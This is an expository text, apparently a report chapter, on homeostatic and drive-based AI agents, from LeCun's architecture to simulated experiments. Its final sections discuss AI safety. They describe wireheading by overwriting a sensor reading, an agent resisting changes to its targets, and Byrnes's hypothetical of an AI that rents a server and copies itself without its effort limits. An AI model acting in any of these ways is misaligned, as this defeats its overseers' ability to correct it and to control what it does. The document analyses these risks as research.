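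Byrnes's account also points to a problem with LeCun's design. A bird overhead looks to a mouse like a growing dark blob. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognize such blobs, but the genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will do so, so they cannot connect those neurons to the escape circuit. Byrnes argues that this is why the steering subsystem has its own, cruder senses. LeCun's intrinsic cost takes its input from the perception module and the world model, both of which learn. This is not a problem for battery charge, because the designer can connect a voltage sensor. But LeCun also suggests a drive that responds to joy in nearby people, and no sensor measures joy. The designer would have to train a joy detector first, then freeze it along with whatever part of perception it relies on.

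LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about anatomy. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes puts in the learning subsystem. Byrnes presents his account as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. He concedes that it resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one, but he rejects that theory's account of evolution because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of both of his subsystems. He also notes that the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and other learning areas, makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. This fits the idea that flexible behaviour needs a large learning subsystem, but the comparison covers only four species and is weak evidence about how a machine has to be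 organized.

### From a fixed signal to a learned desire

The steering subsystem contains no concept of debt or soy sauce, yet people want to pay off their debts and eat sushi. Byrnes attributes such explicit desires to the two subsystems working together.

When a child eats cake for the first time, innate circuits respond to the sweet taste with a reward. Just before that, the child's world model represented a brown, crumbly thing on a plate, and the brain learns that this pattern predicts sweetness and reward. The next day, the thought "I could have some cake" activates part of the same pattern and so produces the same prediction. Because the thought predicts a reward, it persists, and the child begins to plan how to get some cake, perhaps by asking a grandparent. The child has learned to want cake through an innate response to sweetness.

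The household robot came to like blue rugs in much the same way, but only after crossing the rug many times. With a world model, an agent can also value things it has never encountered. If the robot's world model predicted that a charging plate in the attic would work like the one in the hall, the robot could plan how to get there.

Learned desires can also change faster than experience alone would allow. In 2013 the psychologists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats severely salt-deficient. When the lever appeared again, the rats approached it immediately, before tasting the salty water in that state.

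The rats would have stayed away if their brains had stored only "this lever is bad." Byrnes argues that the brain learns to predict the salty taste separately from how good or bad the outcome will be. The steering subsystem can then combine the predicted taste with the body's current need for salt. LeCun's agent could do the same by planning, if its world model predicted the salt and its intrinsic cost accounted for the deficiency. Its critic could easily mispredict the cost, because it had learned only from times when the agent had enough salt.

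### Drives that a programmer might choose

Byrnes sorts the drives a programmer might install into three categories. Category A contains the drives an agent needs to become generally intelligent. He thinks these include curiosity, and perhaps a drive to pay attention to people and language, since an agent with curiosity alone might keep finding patterns in clouds forever. He expects a capable agent could eventually do without the curiosity drive, because it would have learned that finding things out is useful.

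Category B is everything else that is innate in humans, such as hunger, pain, disgust, awe, guilt and sympathy. Byrnes argues that the social drives in this group are not necessary for intelligence. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but can understand science and carry out elaborate plans.

Category C contains all other drives, including those unlike any animal's, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell. The household robot's needs for charge, cool motors and companionship resemble drives from category B. A reward for clean floors, if its makers added one, would belong in category C.

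Byrnes expects developers to install category A drives because their agents won't work without them, and category C drives because they are the most direct way to get a job done. He expects developers to neglect category B because nobody knows how the brain produces sympathy or guilt. This is a forecast about researchers' incentives, and it could be wrong if customers want sociable robots.

LeCun would choose the drives by hand too. He prefers to write an objective and let the agent work out how to meet it, rather than program a behaviour directly or have the agent copy a teacher, because a programmed behaviour can fail as soon as conditions change. But Byrnes points out in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that LeCun never writes out an intrinsic cost in code, and he doubts that the drives LeCun mentions would make an agent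 kind.

### Drives found by search

A designer who chooses drives by hand has to guess what behaviour they will lead to. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, proposes a way to avoid guessing. It distinguishes two things that designers often treat as one: the reward that an agent learns from, and the *fitness* by which somebody outside the agent judges its whole life.

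Their method has an outer and an inner loop. The outer loop picks a candidate reward function. In the inner loop, an agent with no experience lives through a simulated lifetime and learns from that reward, and the experimenters measure its fitness at the end. They repeat this for many candidates and keep the one with the highest average fitness:

best reward function = the candidate for which average lifetime fitness is highest

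In one experiment, the agent lived on a small grid with food in one place and water in another, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Fitness depended only on how long the agent spent without hunger, but the best reward functions also rewarded it for not being thirsty. This extra reward made it easier for the agent to learn to drink before eating.

In another experiment the grid contained boxes, and in one version the boxes held food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward functions in that version rewarded opening boxes even when they were empty. An agent with such a reward function opened empty boxes during the first half of its life, which an observer who saw only that period might call play. As a result, it already had the skill when food appeared.

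The separate reward for drinking helps because the agent has limited time and a limited learning algorithm. An agent that knew everything about the grid and could compute the best plan would gain nothing from the extra reward. The best drives therefore depend on how the agent learns as well as on what it needs. If engineers gave the household robot a better learning algorithm, its existing drives might no longer be the best.

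Singh, Lewis and Barto tested a large set of candidate reward functions without simulating genes. David Ackley and Michael Littman had simulated evolution in 1991. Their creatures inherited a fixed network that rated situations as good or bad, and learned during their lives to bring about the situations it rated as good. Populations with both evolution and learning tended to last longer than those with only one.

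Search has two drawbacks. It takes so many lifetimes that in practice it has to run in simulation, and drives that work well there may not suit a real house. The designer also has to define fitness, which means deciding what counts as a good life for the agent, though no longer how much thirst should matter.

### Curiosity and competence

Some designers leave out regulated variables and reward the agent for learning. This is usually called *intrinsic motivation*, a term that covers any reward an agent computes for itself, and most of the work on it concerns curiosity. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes a simple design in which the agent's world model predicts the result of each action, and the reward is the difference between the predicted and actual results. The policy learns to maximize this reward, so it steers the agent towards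 whatever the world model cannot yet predict.

Such an agent can get stuck on pure randomness. If the household robot finds a television that shows only static, it can never predict the next picture, so it could keep earning reward by watching the screen until its battery ran out.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) instead rewards improvement in the world model's predictions. The test environment is a 30 by 30 grid in which some cells behave predictably and others at random. A perfect world model would still have an error of about 7.07 in the random cells, but zero in the predictable ones. A second network, called the critic, learns to predict the error that will remain after the world model learns from the current visit. The agent's reward is the current error minus this prediction. In a random cell, the reward is roughly 7.07 − 7.07 = 0, so the agent has no incentive to stay. In a predictable cell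 where the error is 5 and the critic predicts 4 after the visit, the reward is 1. Once the world model has learned everything about that cell, the reward there is also zero.

Drives for *competence* reward the agent for affecting its surroundings, as in LeCun's suggested reward for having an observable impact, or for getting better at something. Curiosity and competence drives usually have no set point, although Psi-theory, a model of the mind by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, treats certainty and competence as needs that an agent must keep replenishing.

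A drive with no set point, such as curiosity, is never satisfied. A curious robot stops examining the kitchen when nothing is left to learn there, then looks for something else to explore. This would solve the problem in Hull's theory that an agent with no unmet needs has no reason to do anything. But a robot driven only by curiosity would charge its battery only to keep exploring, much as Toda's fungus-eater ate only to collect more uranium.

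### What researchers have built

Nobody has shown a working version of LeCun's whole architecture. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (February 2022) listed the training of the critic, the configurator and the use of memory as unresolved. The June paper offered the simple scheme for training the critic, but LeCun still called the configurator the "most mysterious" part. He left open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals, as it is supposed to do. He expected the whole project to take many years.

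Most of the progress since then has been on the world model. LeCun favours a type called a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. A trained encoder reduces each video frame to a shorter list of numbers, and a predictor works out the next frame's list from the current one. Because the model doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can leave out details that it could never predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Prediction would be trivially easy if the encoder produced the same list for every frame, so the training also has to make the lists carry information about the frames.

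To plan with such a model, an agent needs a cost, and in the best-known systems the user supplies it as a picture. Gaoyue Zhou, Hengkai Pan, LeCun and Lerrel Pinto did this in *DINO-WM*, which they presented at a machine learning conference in 2025. The user gives the system an image of the desired result, such as a block in a certain position. The system encodes the image as a list of numbers, *z*(goal), and looks for actions whose predicted final state, *z*(final), comes close to it:

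cost = squared distance between *z*(final) and *z*(goal)

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the same idea to real robot arms. Its developers trained a world model on internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The arms could then pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in the recordings, again by planning towards goal images.

This cost resembles a drive because it is a distance the agent tries to reduce to zero. But the target is an arrangement of things outside the robot, and the user changes it with every task. The formula has no term for the robot's battery, so a plan to move a cup has the same cost at 2 per cent charge as at 90. Once the cup is in place, the robot does nothing until somebody gives it another picture, whereas a household robot with built-in drives would go and charge its battery.

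More recent papers in this line are about other parts of the agent. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun wrote with Lucas Maes and others, is about training a JEPA reliably from raw pixels. *LePlanner* (2026) presents a controller for world models, which corresponds to LeCun's actor. The agents in the two curiosity papers have a built-in reward that depends on a world model, as LeCun proposed, but they have no internal variable to keep near a set point.

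LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, AMI Labs. In his announcement, quoted in Fortune (2025), he promised to continue his research programme and build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he described systems that plan their actions "so as to fulfill an objective". That objective could be a fixed drive, but it could also be a target image, such as a picture of a cup on a tray.

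AMI Labs' statement of March 2026, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), describes world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details, which is the JEPA part of the 2022 design. In September 2026, *Billions Chase "Spatial Intelligence"* (Okaz, 2026) relayed a TechCrunch report in which co-founder Michael Rabbat said that the company was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or dates. AMI Labs has not yet demonstrated an agent with an immutable intrinsic cost, and it may not need one for its first customers, because a hospital or factory that buys a planning system will probably want to set the goals itself.

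## What simulated agents with drives have learned to do

For more than a decade, researchers have simulated agents much simpler than LeCun's, with a few regulated variables. These agents have learned to warm themselves before a predicted chill, find the resource they lack, move a simulated body, and search for food that changes location. Most of the results date from before 2025 and come from learning algorithms that are now old. They are still useful because each agent's world is small enough that we can usually work out why the agent learned what it did.

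Some of these simulations do not compare the trained agent's internal variables with those of an untrained agent or an agent with a different reward, so they are weak evidence that the agent learned to meet its needs.

### Preparing for a chill

Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, always after a distinctive signal. Their temperature dropped markedly on the first day, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to counteract the cooling in advance. Hull's theory could not explain this response, because it starts before there is a need for it to reduce.

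Keramati and Gutkin simulated this experiment with an agent whose only internal variable was its temperature. On each trial, the agent perceived the signal and chose between starting a warming response and doing nothing. An hour later, a simulated injection lowered its temperature regardless of its choice. The value of each choice was the discounted sum of the reductions in drive over the next 24 hours. On average across 500 agents, the warming response became steadily more common and the temperature drop shrank. If the signal then came without an injection, the response pushed the temperature above the set point, as it had in the animals.

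An invented example shows why the agent learns this. Suppose the injection lowers the temperature by 2 degrees in the second and third hours, the warming response raises it by 1 degree in all three hours, and the drive is the gap in degrees. An agent that does nothing has gaps of 0, 2 and 2, while one that responds has gaps of 1, 1 and 1. With γ at 0.9 per hour, the discounted sums are 3.42 and 2.71, so responding is better. If no injection comes, the sums are 0 for doing nothing and 2.71 for responding. Responding is therefore better on average only if an injection follows the signal at least about 79 per cent of the time.

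A 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues presents a similar simulation in which a bell predicts the cold and the agent can shiver. The agent learned to shiver at the bell but not in the quiet periods between trials.

These agents had very little to discover, since they had only two options and a reliable signal. The result shows that a reward for reducing the drive is enough to produce anticipation, without a separate mechanism for foresight. Keramati and Gutkin also predict that animals can learn deliberate preparations, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold, whereas the rival theory they describe treats such preparations as only reflexes. The simulation can't show which is right, because the agent's "warming response" could stand for either a reflex or a lever press.

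Another of their simulations gives a testable prediction. An agent presses for food, and after an hour the portions become smaller. In older feedback models, the animal eats whenever its level falls to the set point, so it switches at once to a faster, steady rate of pressing. Keramati and Gutkin's agent tries to keep its level as close as possible to the set point, whether above or below it. With large portions, it does best to wait until it is about half a portion short, so that the meal takes it about half a portion over. When the portions shrink, it is further below the set point than it needs to be, so it presses in a short burst to catch up before settling at the faster rate.

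Keramati and Gutkin also simulated the pigeons that would not work for water delivered into the stomach. They first trained thirsty agents to peck a green key for water, then disabled that key and added a yellow one. Agents that received water by mouth from the yellow key soon switched to it, and stopped pecking as they approached their set point. The other agents received the same amount directly into the stomach, where they could not sense it. Their expectation of water fell to zero and they stopped pecking, although they were still thirsty. This reproduces the pigeons' behaviour, but it also shows that a drive-based agent can fail to meet a need when it has the means. Similarly, a household robot that recognized charging only by the click of its dock might ignore a silent charger.

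### A body that never stays still

In 2021 Laurencon and colleagues simulated an agent whose internal variables drift all the time, so it can never simply stop.

The agent lives in a closed, flat area that contains four resources, each in a fixed place. Each resource replenishes one internal variable. The agent can walk, run, turn, sleep, and consume a resource when it is close enough. It sees only what is in its field of view. Two more variables measure fatigue. Muscle fatigue depends on how far the agent has moved without resting, and sleep fatigue builds up when it has gone too long without recovering. As muscle fatigue rises, the agent becomes unable to run and then unable to walk. Beyond a certain level of sleep fatigue, it can only sleep.

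The agent learns its way around and how its body works by training two neural networks as it acts. One is a small world model that predicts how the agent's body and position will change after an action. The other, much like LeCun's critic, estimates the discounted sum of future drives from any state. The agent usually takes the action that the two networks together predict will lead to the least discomfort, and occasionally takes a random one. Laurencon and colleagues left out the standard techniques for speeding up learning because they wanted to show only that an agent could learn this way from scratch.

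Four maps show how much future discomfort the second network predicted at each location. Each map is for an agent that completely lacks one resource and is otherwise at its set points. The predicted discomfort was lower near the missing resource, so the network had learned which place was good for which need.

However, the maps show only what the agent predicted. Laurencon and colleagues report that the trained agent could locate the resources and identify the ones it needed, but they give no score for its internal variables and no comparison with random actions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the agent learned a useful map, but only weak evidence that it regulated itself well. The simulated world also made regulation easier, since the resources never ran out and nothing happened at random.

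### Movement without a reward for moving

Laurencon's agent could choose "walk" as a single action, but a real robot or animal has to produce a step from many small motor commands. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) had their agent control a simulated body through continuous, low-level motor commands. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network with several layers computes the policy.

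The agent computed its reward entirely from information about its own bodily state. It was not directly rewarded for moving, yet it learned to move in ways that stabilized its internal variables. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues explain this as a side effect of regulation, since a hungry agent has to move to reach food. They also report that a 2024 study by Yoshida and others found that agents learn whole-body movement this way, and that the method also works when part of the input is images.

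The reward in that line of work was not always purely homeostatic. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), a follow-up to Laurencon's model, describes an agent of Yoshida's whose reward also included a penalty based on proprioception, the body's sense of its own position and movement. If the penalty was for effort, it does little to weaken the result, because it would have discouraged movement.

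The 2021 experiments also compared several definitions of homeostatic reward from earlier studies, and rewarding the fall in the drive worked best. At least one alternative, a penalty of (1 − γ) times the drive, has the same best policy, so any difference between the two must come from how easily an agent finds that policy. Suppose the drive is 6, γ is 0.9, and one small movement would lower the drive to 5.9 while another would raise it to 6.1. The penalties would be 0.59 and 0.61, which a learner could easily confuse. The falls in the drive would be +0.1 and −0.1, so the sign alone shows which movement helped.

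According to *CTCS-HRRL*, Yoshida and his co-workers found that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. An agent that earns a point per meal can keep earning reward by eating past its set point. Homeostatic regulation therefore depends on a reward that takes the agent's internal state into account, and not only on the learning algorithm.

### Searching for food that changes place

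Food stayed in one place in Laurencon's world, so an agent that had learned the map could keep using it. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested agents whose food moved. The environment was a three-armed "bandit", a standard test named after slot machines. The agent could choose an arm or rest. Only one arm held food at any time, and an agent that chose it had a 90 per cent chance of getting a meal. On each step there was a 1 per cent chance that the food would move to another arm.

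The agent had a single internal variable, energy, with a set point of 0. Energy fell by 0.05 on every step, and a meal added 0.12. If energy reached 1 or −1, the agent died and a new life began. A life lasted at most 2,000 steps, long enough for the food to move about 20 times. The drive was the square of the gap between energy and its set point, and the reward was 100 times the fall in the drive. Yoshida also subtracted a small penalty for every action except resting, to make the agent's behaviour easier to see.

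These numbers make survival fairly difficult. From the set point, an agent that finds no food starves in 20 steps. One that takes the correct arm every time gains a net 0.058 per step on average and dies of overeating after about 17 steps. To keep its energy steady, it must rest on slightly more than half of its steps. Choosing arms at random doesn't work either, because the agent takes in an average of only 0.036 per step and burns 0.05. To live long, the agent has to find the correct arm, eat in moderation, and notice when the food has moved.

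Yoshida trained the agents with a common algorithm called PPO and tested them at intervals with their networks frozen. A frozen network can still adapt if it has a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next and so works as a short-term memory. Slow training can then produce a network that adapts quickly to new circumstances without further training. Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning*. What an agent could adapt to depended on its inputs:

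| Inputs at each step | Result over 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Current energy | Did not survive for long |
| Current energy and last action | Survived longer |
| Last four energy readings and last action | Survived longer still |
| Current energy, last action and last reward | Quickly reached the 2,000-step limit |

An agent that observes only its energy level can detect that its energy is low but not which arm had no food. In Yoshida's example, such an agent survived only while the food happened to stay in one particular arm. If the agent also observes its last action, it can connect an energy rise of 0.07 with the arm it just chose. With several past energy readings, it can detect the rise directly instead of having to remember the previous level.

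One empty try is usually bad luck, because even the correct arm gives no food one time in ten. After two empty tries in a row at an arm that just held food, there is about an even chance that the food has moved. The successful agent in the example switched arms as the food moved and kept its energy under control.

Yoshida gave no reward for novelty or for trying other arms. The agent searched because searching had kept earlier versions of it close to the set point. A curious agent, by contrast, would keep exploring even when fully fed. Energy readings did not fully replace being given the reward, since the agent that received its reward as an input learned more efficiently than any agent that had to infer it from those readings.

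### One learner for all needs, or one for each

Agents with several needs face a further difficulty, because an agent that finds water first has to use it and still look for food. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of agent. One had a single network that learned from one reward combining all the needs, and the other had a separate network and reward for each need.

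The agents lived on a grid with a different resource concentrated near each corner. An agent saw its four internal variables and the amount of each resource in the three-by-three block of squares around it. Each variable started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 per step. Staying in one corner would therefore restore one variable while the others ran down. An agent moved one square at a time and had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn in.

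Both designs used deep Q-networks, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring. In the modular design, all four networks score every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. For example, the food network might score north at 4 and east at 1, while the water network scores them at 0 and 2 and the other two networks score both at 0. The totals are then 4 for north and 3 for east, so the agent goes north. After it eats, the food network's scores fall and the agent turns east.

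To make the comparison fair, Dulberg and colleagues gave each design about 1.09 million trainable parameters in total. They used a discount factor of 0.5 for both because it suited the single learner best. They also checked beforehand that the single learner could reach a range of set points.

Reinforcement learning agents usually start with a period of random actions, because otherwise they may settle for the first thing that works. The researchers varied this period from one step to 10,000 steps and measured how far the internal variables were from their set points in the second half of the agent's life. The single learner did better with longer periods. With only one random step, the modular agent did as well as the best single learners, or better.

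Dulberg and colleagues hypothesize that the behavior one network has already learned serves as exploration for the others. When the agent goes to the food corner because it is hungry, the water network learns about squares it would not have led the agent to. As the needs alternate, the agent travels around the grid, and all four networks learn from every trip. The comparison is consistent with this hypothesis but does not isolate the cause.

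The researchers also tested how the agents handled a disturbance. After 15,000 steps, they fixed one internal variable at 20, a value no network had encountered, and left it there. The agent could not change that variable but could still regulate the other three. Averaged over 50 runs, the modular agent kept those three close to their set points. The single learner's variables moved away from their set points and showed no clear recovery.

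Dulberg and colleagues expected a network that serves one need to be less sensitive to changes in the others. The drive formula suggests another reason. They set its exponents at *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, so the stuck variable, which is 15 units from its set point, adds 15⁴ = 50,625 inside the square root. If another variable is 1 unit short and the agent corrects it, the drive falls from about 225.002 to 225, and the agent earns a reward of about 0.002. Without the stuck variable, the same correction would earn 1. The modular agent still earns 1 because each network's reward depends only on its own variable.

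The single learner lost nearly all of its incentive to look after its other needs. This is an extreme form of the effect that makes food less rewarding to a very thirsty agent. Its failure may therefore be partly due to how the formula combines needs rather than to having one learner. Testing a single learner rewarded with the sum of the four separate drives would help separate these explanations.

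The same four researchers extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). In various environments, the modular agents again explored without added randomness and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept regulating themselves well as the number of needs grew. Based on supporting analyses, the researchers attributed the agents' robustness to this exploration and to a more efficient representation of the environment.

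A drawback of the modular design is that each network scores actions as if its preferred action will be taken at every later step, although the other networks' scores may lead to a different choice. Adding the scores together can therefore produce poor compromises, such as setting off for the food corner and turning back halfway. The 2022 paper suggests that an additional learner could adjust the weight given to each need.

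### Game characters that seek novelty or competence

Another way to get an agent to explore is to reward exploration itself. Kathryn Merrick of the University of Sydney tried this in *Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds* (2008) with nonplayer characters, the computer-controlled inhabitants of a game. Their motives have no set points, so they are not drive-based agents in the strict sense, but they show how much the choice of motive matters when the algorithm and the environment stay the same.

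The characters lived in a simulated village with a mine, a smithy, a forest and a carpenter's shop. They could dig ore, smelt it and forge weapons, or cut timber and make furniture. The village had 52 states and 24 actions. Merrick tested three rewards, with 20 characters for each:

- *Interest* rewarded events that were moderately unfamiliar. Very familiar events earned little, and so did very strange ones, which keeps a character from becoming fixated on random events in the way that a curious robot might on television static.
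- *Interest with competence* also rewarded tasks that the character had partly learned. It measured this by how much the character's estimates were still changing, and a moderate amount of change earned the most. The character received whichever of the two rewards was larger.
- The *baseline* rewarded one task at a time. On each step there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the character's current task would become the new goal.

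Merrick counted a task as learned once the number of actions a character took to repeat it had become stable over 20 repetitions. After 50,000 steps, characters with either motive had learned 17 to 23 of the 53 possible tasks, while the baseline characters had learned about five. Adding competence to interest made no clear difference at this stage.

Merrick then repeated the experiment but changed the village after 50,000 steps. Monsters appeared and broke the forge and the lathe, so characters could no longer make weapons or furniture, but they could kill the monsters with a pick or an axe. The baseline characters learned roughly two more tasks. The motivated characters learned between 7 and 12 more, and those with both interest and competence motives learned significantly more than those with interest alone. Merrick attributes this difference to their preference for tasks they were not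 yet good at. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of competence, because she also changed the shape of the interest curve for these characters.

Characters with identical programs sometimes took up different trades. One spent most of its time forging weapons and another making furniture, because different early experiences had made different tasks interesting to them. A third character switched from woodworking to killing monsters when the village changed.

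The number of tasks learned does not measure whether a character could keep itself alive. Merrick pointed out that learning by trial and error could be fatal for characters that can die, and suggested adding body-like variables so that they would protect themselves. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues likewise treats curiosity rewards and drive-based rewards as complementary, since curiosity helps a drive-based agent find what it needs.

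### From small worlds to open ones

In a simulation, a researcher can change one part of an agent and keep the rest the same. Yoshida changed the inputs, and the agent began to search. He and his co-workers replaced a food reward with one based on the agent's internal state, and the agent began to regulate itself. These comparisons are good evidence that regulating a few variables can produce fairly complex behaviour that no programmer specified.

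These results are much weaker evidence about what would happen in an open world. Yoshida and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their reward could be simple because its complexity was "outsourced" to the interaction between the body and the environment. If so, a simple environment limits what an agent can learn. Yoshida's 2025 agent, for example, learned to search three places because its environment had three. The designers of each of these worlds also made sure that the agent's actions could meet its needs and that its sensors picked up what mattered.

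Mistakes also did less harm in these simulations than a household robot's would. Yoshida's agent could starve as many times as its training required, and no level of hunger or thirst ended a run for Dulberg's agent.

Researchers have since moved beyond some of these limits. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to eating over longer periods, and work from 2025 gives agents a drive that depends on a partner's needs. The 2025 review cites a 2024 preprint as showing that homeostatic rewards can work on a physical robot, but it still describes robotics as a potential application.

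It is also unclear how many needs such an agent could handle. Laurencon and colleagues warned that a large number of internal variables could prevent their algorithm from settling on a good policy. The modular agents of 2023 coped well with additional needs, but only in simulated environments. In an open world, an agent would also have needs that its designer had not thought to include, and adding more networks would not help with those.

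## Agents that satisfy the drive and neglect the task

In most of the simulations described so far, an agent could lower its drive only by doing what the designer intended, such as walking to the food. A real machine may have an easier way. If the household robot could overwrite its battery reading with "80 per cent", its drive would fall as it does when it charges at the dock, but the battery would keep draining. This is called *wireheading*, in which an agent changes its reward signal, or the reading used to calculate it, instead of the state of the world that the signal should track.

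Some researchers hope set points will make agents safer, partly because an agent that can fully meet a need has less to gain from any such trick.

### The case for set points

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, starts from a familiar worry about agents that maximize a quantity without limit. The standard example is a machine that makes paperclips, never has enough of them, and uses up everything within reach to make more. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues that living things don't behave like this, because too much food or heat harms them as surely as too little. He would give an agent several targets and penalize it for missing any of them in either direction:

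reward = −[*w*₁ × (target₁ − actual₁)² + *w*₂ × (target₂ − actual₂)² + …]

The weights *w* set how much each need counts. The formula penalizes the agent for gaps, while Keramati and Gutkin reward it for closing them. Either way, the agent does best near its targets.

Because the gaps are squared, the agent gains more by narrowing a large gap than a small one, so it has little reason to perfect one need while another is far from its target. It also can't make up for thirst by eating double, because eating past the target creates a second gap. An agent that maximized a sum of quantities with no upper limit could pursue whichever was easiest to get and ignore the rest.

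Such an agent also has a reason to stop once it has made its 100 paperclips and its other needs are in range, and staying idle limits the damage it might do. Pihlakas expects it to accept correction too. Its designers would build it on the assumption that its targets may change, so it would have no strong incentive to protect the current ones.

That last claim is the weakest part of the case, because it relies on an assumption that the formula doesn't include. If an agent judges its future by its present targets, replacing those targets will usually make it do worse by that standard, so it has some reason to prevent the change. Pihlakas lists changing targets among the open problems and says the details still need work and testing.

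Pihlakas lists several other problems. An agent that always corrected its largest gap would spend most of its time walking back and forth between food and water. A target that the agent can never reach could take all of its attention, and something similar happened to Dulberg's single learner when one of its variables was stuck. Some needs return after the agent has met them, as a person's need for novelty does the next day, so the agent's idleness is only temporary. Goals such as earning money have no natural target, so for these Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns, where each further gain counts for less. He would even limit the need for safety, because an agent with an unlimited need to confirm that it was harmless might use all its resources on checking.

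### A lazy agent with a tireless copy

Steven Byrnes, whose two-subsystem account of the brain appeared earlier, objected in a comment on the post that an agent with modest goals may still build another agent that isn't modest. He imagines an AI whose only goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It is also lazy and finds every thought and action mildly unpleasant, so it won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy its code there, and delete the part that makes effort unpleasant. The copy would work tirelessly to make the 100 paperclips ever more secure.

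An example with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen despite a set point. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a thief takes 10 of the paperclips. The theft would leave a squared gap of 100, so the expected loss is 0.01. The agent won't build a fortress if that takes 5 units of effort, but it will make the copy if renting the server takes only 0.001. The set point keeps the possible gain small, but some gain remains as long as the future is uncertain, and the agent will pursue it if the effort is small enough. Having several needs doesn't remove the problem because, as Byrnes points out, the agent can eat lunch while its copy builds the fortress.

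Pihlakas agreed that this could happen. His main answer was that set points are only one of several properties a safe agent needs. He also denied that making the copy would have no consequences for the original agent, which would be responsible, including legally, for whatever the copy did. He added that a properly built copy would share all of the original's needs and would stop building walls when they began to harm one of those needs. Finally, he argued that someone who orders 100 paperclips probably means to take them away, so the task doesn't require keeping 100 in the bin forever.

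The point about the order answers only the example. The objection still applies to goals that have to hold over time, such as keeping a battery charged. Legal responsibility restrains an agent only if the penalty would raise its drive. Describing a properly built copy does not explain why the agent would build it when a carelessly built one would guard the paperclips better. Pihlakas's argument about side effects is stronger. If building the fortress would leave the agent far from some other target, the agent has a reason not to start. But this protects only what the designer included among the agent's needs.

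*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes a similar objection about superintelligent AI. It argues that "push the world this way" is a simpler and more stable rule than "push a little, and build nothing that pushes harder", and that training is unlikely to reliably produce an AI that keeps to the more complicated rule while modifying itself. This is a prediction without experimental support. Another commenter on Pihlakas's post thought that set points suited agents of roughly human intelligence and speed that could not make large numbers of copies of themselves. That limit seems reasonable, because the agent in Byrnes's example has to be able to make a copy with little effort.

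Pihlakas has planned a test in which an agent can create helpers. Some helpers respect targets and others maximize without limit, and the agent has to learn not to create the maximizers. The test would show whether the agent can tell them apart, but not whether a more capable agent would have a reason to prefer a maximizer.

### Learning when to stop eating

Pihlakas has already tested something simpler, whether common learning algorithms can keep to a target at all. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes eight main environments on a grid of 5 by 5 squares inside a wall. In one, the agent loses points whenever its food level is below a lower threshold or above an upper one. Another applies the same rule to both food and water. A supplementary environment simply rewards eating.

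Pihlakas trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three different networks. Each trial had about a million training steps, and there were 100 trials. He then tested the agents on new layouts and compared them with random actions and with rules that he wrote by hand. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024. These are the average scores:

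| Task | Random actions | Trained agents | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The DQN agents and GPT-4o-mini were about as good as the handwritten rules at eating without limit, but no better than about the level of random actions at eating in moderation. Keeping the layout the same in training and testing helped a little, but the best score for keeping food in range was still −72.91. The task was possible, since the handwritten rules could do it.

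Yoshida's agents, which also used PPO, did learn to eat and rest in the right proportions. The form of the reward may explain the difference. Pihlakas penalized the agent for being out of range, whereas Yoshida rewarded a fall in the drive, which had worked best when he and his colleagues compared several definitions. Pihlakas did not test this explanation. His results show that these algorithms struggle with this scoring system, but not that agents in general can't learn to keep to a set point.

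The scores for GPT-4o-mini are weak evidence, because Pihlakas could run only one trial per task. The model saw its rewards for 400 steps and then acted for another 400 without seeing them. It is also much less capable than current models.

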